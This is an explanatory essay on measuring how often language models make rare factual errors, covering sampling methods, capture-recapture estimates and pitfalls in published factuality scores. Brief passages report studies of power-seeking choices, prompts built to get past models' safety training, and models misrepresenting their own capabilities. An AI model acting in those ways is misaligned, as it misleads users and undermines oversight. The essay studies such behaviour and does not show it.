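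Gemini miscalculated 35 × 43, and gpt-oss-20b calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons and used 16 teaspoons per cup, when a US cup holds 48.

To exploit this concentration, the researchers used the cross-entropy method, an established way of estimating the probability of rare events. It learns how often to pick each value:

1. The program starts with all values of a variable equally likely.
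2. It draws a batch of questions and puts them to the model.
3. It keeps the questions that the model failed and calculates the share of failures that each value accounts for. It weights each failure by μ(x)/q(x), so that values it already favours do not gain an unfair advantage.
4. It moves each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share. If the batch contained no failures, it leaves the probabilities alone.
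5. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned probabilities with the original equal ones. If the equal ones make up 10% of the mix, every question stays possible and no failure can count as more than ten.
6. It estimates the failure rate by importance sampling from this mix.

In the juggling problem, the second fraction has 31 possible values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of about 3%. If it accounts for 82% of failures in each round, its probability rises to 11% after the first round and to about 55% after the tenth.

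The program learns about each variable separately. It can make both 35 and 43 more likely, but it cannot learn that they cause failures only together, so it uses some calls on harmless pairs. Like the searches in earlier sections, it also has to find a failure before it can start learning. At a failure rate of 0.025%, a first batch of 500 questions has only a 12% chance of containing one.

### How much the method saved

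The researchers compared how many questions each method needed to reach a confidence interval of the same width, including the questions used for learning. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem with votes of 16. For the other combinations of model and template, the saving ranged from almost none to 17-fold. With votes of 4, the method saved almost nothing for Gemini on the fruit problem because scattered errors hid the pattern.

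A tester starting from scratch might save less than Kim and colleagues report. They compared many batch sizes and reported the best results, which they could do because they had already collected answers to the questions and were resampling them. They also count a vote as one call however many answers it contains. This is fair when comparing two ways of choosing questions, but a vote of 16 answers actually takes 16 calls.

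With votes of 16, the estimated failure rates were:

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish attached to a larger animal | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Rolling a die | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popping corn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31% | None seen | 0.095% |
| Juggling | 0.11% | 0.052% | None seen |

On the fish problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. A test of 1,000 questions is too small to show this difference, because the expected number of failures is only 0.6 for Qwen and 0.25 for gpt-oss-20b. The ranking also depends on the problem, since Gemini failed about seven times as often as gpt-oss-20b on the popcorn problem but about an eighth as often on the dice problem.

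The study did not measure five-nines reliability. The lowest failure rate the researchers estimated was 0.017%, or 99.98% accuracy. They left out 9 of the 27 combinations of model and template because they saw no failures. These may include the most reliable combinations, but the researchers could give only an upper bound of 0.00053% on their failure rates, at 99% confidence. The estimated rates are also for votes among several answers, while a user usually reads only one. On the fish problem, Qwen failed 0.061% of votes among 16 answers and 0.15% of votes among 4, so its failure rate for single answers is probably above 0.15%.

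The researchers chose small models because of the cost. They expect the method to help less when a model's errors are spread out, as with a model that is weak at the task.

### What a factual version would need

No ready-made equivalent exists for factual questions. The method suits arithmetic templates because the same fraction appears in thousands of questions, so a model's failure on one is evidence about the others, whereas a station's opening date may appear in only one question. A factual version would need variables that many facts share, such as the kind of fact, the country, the decade, the number of page views and the direction of the question. Errors cluster around rarely mentioned facts, so some of these variables should help.

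Another option is to rank individual questions by risk. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) does this for questions about terms whose definitions the researchers withheld. A small open model, the proxy, gives each question a score,

risk = 1 − (the proxy's probability for the correct answer).

The error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest-risk group to 52.3% in the highest, and reweighting gave an overall rate of 13.2%. A question the tested model got wrong has a higher risk score than one it got right about 85% of the time. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing factual knowledge, but an error rate of 13.2% is far from rare. A proxy may rank questions less well for a model that fails only one question in 10,000.

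A tester could combine these ideas using Wikidata. They would weight a large set of facts by how often people ask about them, score each one with a small model, divide them into risk groups, and sample every group. A person would then check each apparent failure, because label errors would otherwise distort the estimate.

The low-risk group would limit what such a test could show. If it contained 90% of the questions, the tester would need about 27,000 correct answers from that group alone to show that the group added no more than 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate.

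### Methods for still rarer events

Researchers have developed other methods for estimating the rate of failures too rare to count, mostly for dangerous behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they fed random strings, such as unconnected English words, to tiny models with one, two or four layers. They used several methods to estimate how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the most likely next one. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 model calls. They ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities.

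Importance sampling, which uses the model's internal calculations to find inputs that make the target token more likely, gave the best results. The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the point where the model outputs the token. One version splits each of n recordings into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, treating the parts as independent, so about 65,000 recordings yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

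Extrapolation came second, but it does not require finding a failure. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the model's input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

A follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that the search for inputs can be a weak point. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Their method also works with internal activity, but approaches the rare event in stages. For instance, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could be split into five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. Their method was generally more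 accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older extrapolation method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

### Forecasting the worst question

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how bad the worst query would be once a model was in wide use. They measured the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted response, even if no such response had yet appeared. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities, p, grew with the number of queries, n. Their forecast assumes that

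−ln p ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k come from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 questions have an error probability above 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have one above 1%. If p is the error probability exceeded by the worst 1 in n questions, then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in n, it will reach about 2.05 at n = 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 questions would have an error probability of about 13%.

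The researchers tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on power-seeking and similar choices. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and some forecasts missed by much more. The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries.

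A forecast of the worst question is often useless for factual errors, because testers can usually find some question that the model always gets wrong. A related forecast in the same paper would be more helpful. It estimates the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, even when the test set contains no such queries. A company could use it on a narrow set of important questions, such as drug doses, on which its model had not yet made an error.

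### Estimating how often one prompt fails

Other methods estimate how often a model fails when it answers the same prompt many times. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) divides the sampling among groups of partly written answers. Suppose a model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look as if they may fail. The method continues 50 copies from those two, with a weight of 0.04% each, and 50 from the other 98, with a weight of 1.96% each. If five of the copies from the first group fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs.

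In a test where about 1 in 80,000 children's stories was toxic, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. A version that grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling. Even the best version's estimates varied a lot, with a standard deviation over 40 runs of about 1.5 times their average. Testers can reuse the same samples if they change the definition of a failure.

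*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers. For harmful requests, 1,000 samples drawn this way gave results similar to those from 10,000 samples drawn directly.

The ALE method of Reichherzer and colleagues applies when a developer has trained a model to stop making a certain kind of error. They studied Qwen3-8B after training it to write more secure code. ALE compares the model's word probabilities before and after this training, then reverses the change and extends it past the original model until the failure is common. In their main example, 124 of the 1,024 answers generated this way (12%) failed.

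ALE then estimates the real models' failure rates by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with the number of steps from the amplified model. The trained model in this example is 5.5 steps away. If each step cut the failure rate by a factor of five, the amplified model's 12% would become about 0.0017% for the trained model. ALE gets the slope of the line from the probabilities of the words in the failed answers, so it needs only one batch of graded answers.

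Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, at true rates as low as a few in 100,000. The largest error was an underestimate by a factor of about eight. Importance sampling with the same answers was sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 70, because the amplified model rarely wrote the faulty programs that the real model wrote. A factual test could have the same problem if the questions a tester favours expose different errors from those users encounter.

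None of these studies measured factual errors:

| Study | Failure | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong arithmetic | Questions | Answers only |
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen next token | Inputs | Model internals |
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous instructions, power-seeking choices | Queries | Response probabilities or many repeated answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories, harmful answers | Answers to one prompt | Model internals |
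| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | Answers to one prompt | Word probabilities from two versions of the model |

Kim and colleagues' approach is the most promising for facts. It works with any model that a tester can question, and it looks for differences between questions, which account for most of the errors of a consistent model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How many failures nobody has found

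A developer who fixes errors one at a time may also want to know how many distinct ones remain. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates this from the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures. If it also found a quarter of all failures, its 50 finds imply a total of 200:

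N ≈ n₁n₂/m = 40 × 50/10 = 200.

The two teams have found 80 different failures, so about 120 remain. A version that corrects for small samples, the Chapman estimate, is

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

which gives 189. With only 10 shared failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 110 to 270.

The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy failures. Suppose there are 300 failures, 100 easy to find and 200 hard. Each team finds 30 of the easy ones, with 9 in common. One team finds 10 of the hard ones and the other finds 20, with 1 in common. The teams have again found 40 and 50 failures in total, with 10 in common, so the formula still gives 200. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct 100 and 200, but the estimate for the hard group is very unreliable because it is based on a single shared failure.

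Two searches for a language model's errors are likely to have this problem, since both tend to find the errors that are easiest to provoke. The estimate leaves out failures that neither search could have found, such as those on facts missing from a knowledge base that both used.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 10 of the second team's 50 reported errors are false alarms that the first team did not report, the estimate should be 40 × 40/10 = 160, not 200. The estimate is also too high if the teams search different subjects, or record one error under two wordings and fail to match them. The teams should confirm each failure before counting it and match failures by the underlying fact.

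Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), an early study applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it on synthetic data to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from logs. A tester could check the method on factual errors by running two searches on a set of questions small enough to ask in full.

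Turing's estimator, which Kalai and colleagues used for facts that appear only once in training text, can estimate the chance that the next error will be of a new kind. A tester takes errors from a random sample of real prompts and sorts them into failure modes. If 15 of 60 errors belong to modes that appear only once, about a quarter of future errors should come from modes the tester has not seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how often a machine-learning system in use will face a situation that testing has barely covered.

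This estimate needs many errors to be reliable. The guarantee that Kalai and colleagues quote allows it to be off by up to 67 percentage points with 60 errors, and up to 5 points with 10,000. The errors must also come from random sampling, because a search guided by earlier failures will keep finding the same failure modes and make the unseen share look too small.

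## What reported factuality scores can and cannot show

A failure rate describes one model on one population of prompts, but companies and testing firms often publish only the percentage. At the end of 2026, those percentages vary widely. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the same test, 79%, yet its hallucination rate works out at more than 50%. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model a rate of 4.2%, but on an internal hallucination benchmark, so the figure is hardly comparable with Gemini's 4%.

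### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues had a language model write the original 6,000 closed-book questions from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered fully correctly), and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

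Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions fully correctly and has a net score of 67, so it got about 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% it didn't answer fully correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini's net score is at most 64. Since its hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy is at most about 65%. Gemini therefore got between 1.4% and 4% of all the questions wrong, compared with Fable's 12%, but it also answered far fewer correctly.

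Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose Gemini's accuracy is 60%, so that it is wrong on 1.6% of questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, Fable scores 79 − 12L per 100 questions and Gemini scores 60 − 1.6L. Gemini scores higher when L is above about 1.8.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. The next lowest was 12%. By contrast, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for a Google model that tests had found to be the most accurate available.

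Scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In an April 2026 version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%.

The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which makes some of these comparisons unreliable. The model in the first section got 700 of 1,000 questions right and 60 wrong, and abstained on 240. If the testers drop 200 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5% and its net score from 64 to 55. Its hallucination rate stays at 60/300, or 20%, because that rate counts only wrong answers and abstentions. Removing easy questions is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in the lowest rate from 17% to 4%. Net scores rose even though removing easy questions tends to lower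 them.

### FACTS

Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite (Cheng et al.) reports accuracy separately for different tasks. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. The closed-book questions are ones that five open-weight models had all failed.

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% from memory in the 2025 results, but the other 69% is not a rate of false answers because it includes every question the model declined. These results also predate the current generation of models and are not comparable to Fable 5.2's 79% on AA-Omniscience, which uses different questions.

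### Conversations that users flagged

In one test, OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a newer model respond. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures, the share of responses with any factual error and the share that repeat the error the user flagged. OpenAI needs both because a new model can avoid the old error but make a different one.

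Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at the settings where the models reason least. OpenAI also included the test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from early October, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI warns that error rates on conversations that users flagged for factual errors should be much higher than in ordinary use, because these are the cases most likely to provoke errors. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks when a small railway station opened and gets a plausible but wrong year has no reason to flag the answer. Some users will have flagged answers that were right.

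An older result, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, comes closer to ordinary use. It gives error rates for GPT-5 and earlier models on ChatGPT traffic when the models could search the web.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
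| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

One error rate is a share of claims and the other is a share of responses, so neither can be worked out from the other alone. GPT-5 with thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. If 4.5% of them were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 29% of responses would contain a wrong claim. Only 4.8% contained a major one, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or bunched in a few responses. Readers who care about small details need a different column from those who care only about serious mistakes. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little, because OpenAI's checker for GPT-5 agreed with people on only 75% of claims.

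Sometimes a company publishes only the relative reduction in errors, which doesn't show how often errors still occur. In its announcement of an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, OpenAI said that on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That could be a fall from 50% to 16%, in which case a lawyer would still have to check every response, or from 1% to 0.32%, which is about one response in 300.

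### Two scores for one model in a day

A model can have more than one reported score on the same benchmark. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of Astra's launch page. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies from 3 September, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's therefore rose from about 3 to nearly 5, then fell again.

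OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That explanation is reasonable, but such variation is as large as the score itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's system card gave barely any details of the benchmark and left out the number of test items. The 95% interval around 4.2% would be 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000.

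The benchmark may test what models say about their own capabilities rather than facts about the world. OpenAI lists it in the alignment part of its results table, and says in the same announcement that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, so this is probably the same test. If so, the 4.2% mostly measures false statements such as a model claiming that it can open a file when it can't.

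The table also gives each model's best score across levels of reasoning effort. Astra may score differently for a company that runs it at a lower setting to save money.

### Choosing questions by failure

Suppose two models each answer the same 10,000 questions, and each gets a different 500 of them wrong. A tester who keeps only some of the questions can make either model rank higher by choosing which ones to keep.

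| Questions kept | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| The 500 that A got wrong | 0% | 100% |
| The 500 that B got wrong | 100% | 0% |
| Both sets of 500 | 50% | 50% |

B's error rate on the questions A failed is the fraction of A's failures that B shares, so it measures how much the two models' errors overlap. With the same overall accuracy, B would score 95% on these questions if the errors were independent, since it would share 25 of A's 500 failures, and 0% if the two models failed exactly the same questions.

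Chance makes the comparison worse. Suppose half of A's 500 failures were on questions it always gets wrong, and half were on questions it gets wrong one time in ten. If A answers all 500 again, it will get about 225 right. A company could release A again under a new name and report that it had fixed 45% of the errors. To avoid this, the tester has to rerun the old model along with the new one.

Flagged conversations can overstate a new model's improvement because they contain earlier models' errors and leave out the new model's. A model that made just as many mistakes as its predecessor, but on different questions, would look much better on them. Astra probably did improve, since it also made fewer errors of any kind on these conversations, including errors that no user had flagged. But these results don't show how much it improved on ordinary conversations. A fair test would add a random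 sample of conversations that nobody flagged.

OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in its tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Other models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them, and that the test does not represent real traffic. Some of the gap is real progress and some comes from the choice of prompts, but the two scores alone do not show how much comes from each.

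Benchmark builders do something similar when they filter out easy questions. The filter lowers every model's score, but it most lowers the scores of the models used for filtering (to zero, in SealQA's hardest set) and of any models that share their gaps. SimpleQA filtered with OpenAI's own models, which put OpenAI at a disadvantage on its own test. Cheng and colleagues filtered with five open-weight models, which is fairer for comparing leading products, although a product closely related to one of the five could still be at a disadvantage.

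Scores from adaptive searches are even harder to compare, since each model gets its own questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than GPT-4o on open questions in HalluHunter's last round, but this does not show that Claude knew more. A model also scores better if its errors are hard to find. Suppose model A is the one from the first section, whose 500 errors in a million questions are mostly about railway stations, while model B makes 1,000 errors, scattered evenly. A search that reaches the station questions will report an error rate of 20% for A, while any search will report about 0.1% for B, even though B makes twice as many errors overall.

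To compare models after a search for errors, testers can give every model all the questions on which the search found an error by any of them. This still favours models whose errors the search missed, so testers also need to give every model the same random sample of questions.

### Whether searches show that scores are inflated

When a search finds many errors in a model with a high benchmark score, the score may have been inflated, or the search may only have confirmed what everyone knew, that hard questions exist. People who take the first view can point to the gap between published results and users' experience. For example, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, contrasted the model's record scores with developers' complaints of instability and more hallucinations. But developers who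 complain, like users who flag errors, are not a random sample.

A calculation can decide between the two readings when the score claims to describe a particular population of prompts. The overall failure rate must be at least

share of prompts in the weak area × failure rate in that area.

Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot on a random sample of customers' questions and reports a failure rate of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.3% to 0.8%. Testers later find that the chatbot is bad at liquid doses for children, and it fails on 20% of a random sample of such questions. If these questions make up 0.5% of what customers ask, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is consistent with the reported score. If they make up 10%, they add 2 points, and the score must be wrong. The score conflicts with the finding once their share exceeds 4%, because these failures alone would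 then push the overall rate above 0.8%.

The 20% has to come from a fresh sample of questions about children's doses. The list of failures from the search would give 100%.

The charge of inflation would also be stronger if a model scored lower on new questions written to the same rules, or lower on private questions than on public ones. Failures on questions that users almost never ask, or that qualified people also fail, would support the other reading.

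Most published searches show that models make factual errors but not how often users encounter them, because the researchers did not measure how often people ask the questions they found. The hardest benchmarks may make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. GPT-5 answered 39% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but when it could think and search, only 4.8% of its responses to ChatGPT traffic contained a major false claim. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so the first figure is a poor guide to the second.

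Still, a search can show that some users face a much higher failure rate than the average, which is more than showing that hard questions exist. A parent of small children may ask about liquid doses every week. For that parent, an average over all customers is of little use, because the relevant failure rate is much closer to 20% than to 0.5%, and only the search revealed that higher rate.

### Leaked questions and private tests

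Scores can also be too high because the model has seen the questions. Test questions and their answers end up on public websites, and developers train models on text from the web. If a model has learned the answers to a share ℓ of the test questions and its true error rate is e, its measured error rate is

(1 − ℓ) · e.

If half the questions have leaked, a model that errs on 2% of similar questions will appear to err on 1%.

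When test answers leak, the tested facts no longer represent the untested ones, because the model has had extra help with the tested facts alone. This problem is subtler than cheating, since a model that learned a date from a leaked answer does know the date.

One way to check for leaked questions is to compare scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it released the revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Net scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Leaks would have raised the public scores. For example, a model with a net score of 40 that had learned the answers to a tenth of the public questions would score 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 on them.

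This is good evidence that publishing some of the questions did not raise scores in general, although an average over 86 models could hide a few exceptions. The evidence also does not rule out that both sets have leaked, because testing a model through a company's service means sending the company the private questions. If the company trained on them, scores on the public and private sets could rise together.

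Another safeguard is to test models on new questions. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, because models might have learned about old software flaws in training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a version built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop does not measure the effect of having seen the old flaws in training, but it shows that a perfect score on an old test does not guarantee a high score on a newer one.

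This approach won't work unchanged for closed-book facts, because a model's training data can't include events that happened after training. The tester has to write new questions about old facts, such as the stops on a 1911 railway timetable that no test has used.

A double-blind evaluation would keep private questions from the model's developer without giving the question writers access to the model itself. A computer that neither side controls could run the test and release only the agreed results. But this secrecy would make mistakes in the test harder to find. Google's researchers could correct SimpleQA because its questions were public. In a sealed test, a wrong reference answer would count against models that answered correctly, and their developers, unable to see the question, could not object. Someone independent would need to review the apparent failures before anyone published a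 score.

### What a report should state

Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like companies to say what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. That would have explained Astra's change from 4.2% to 2% and back. A reader also needs to know what the original number meant, which takes six pieces of information:

- The input distribution. This includes who wrote or asked the questions, how the testers chose among them, and which models they used to filter out easy ones.
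- The denominator. The simplest way to give it is to publish the number of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers, from which readers can calculate any of the usual rates.
- An interval, with the number of different questions and the number of attempts at each.
- The label-error rate among the apparent failures, and the number of passes that someone checked.
- The tools and settings, such as web search, the level of reasoning and the exact version of the model.
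- The search budget and the failures found, if there was a search. Twenty failures in 500 model calls suggest a much weaker model than twenty in 500,000, provided that the search method was the same.

The pharmacy could report all of this in one paragraph. It might say that it drew 20,000 questions at random from those its customers asked in October, and asked the current version of its chatbot each one once, with web search on and reasoning at the default level. The grader marked 19,100 answers correct and 61 false, and the chatbot declined the other 839 questions. A pharmacist read the 61 answers and found that the reference answer was at fault in 25 cases. That leaves 36 real errors, or 0.18% of all questions (95% interval 0.13% to 0.25%). A separate search for failures used 5,000 model calls and produced 140 confirmed failures, 95 of them about liquid doses for children. The pharmacy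 did not count these 140 failures in the error rate.

The pharmacist also read 1,000 of the answers that the grader had passed and found no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the passed answers could still be wrong, which is more than the 0.18% error rate the pharmacy reported. The pharmacy should either state this limit next to its error rate or have the pharmacist read more of the passed answers.
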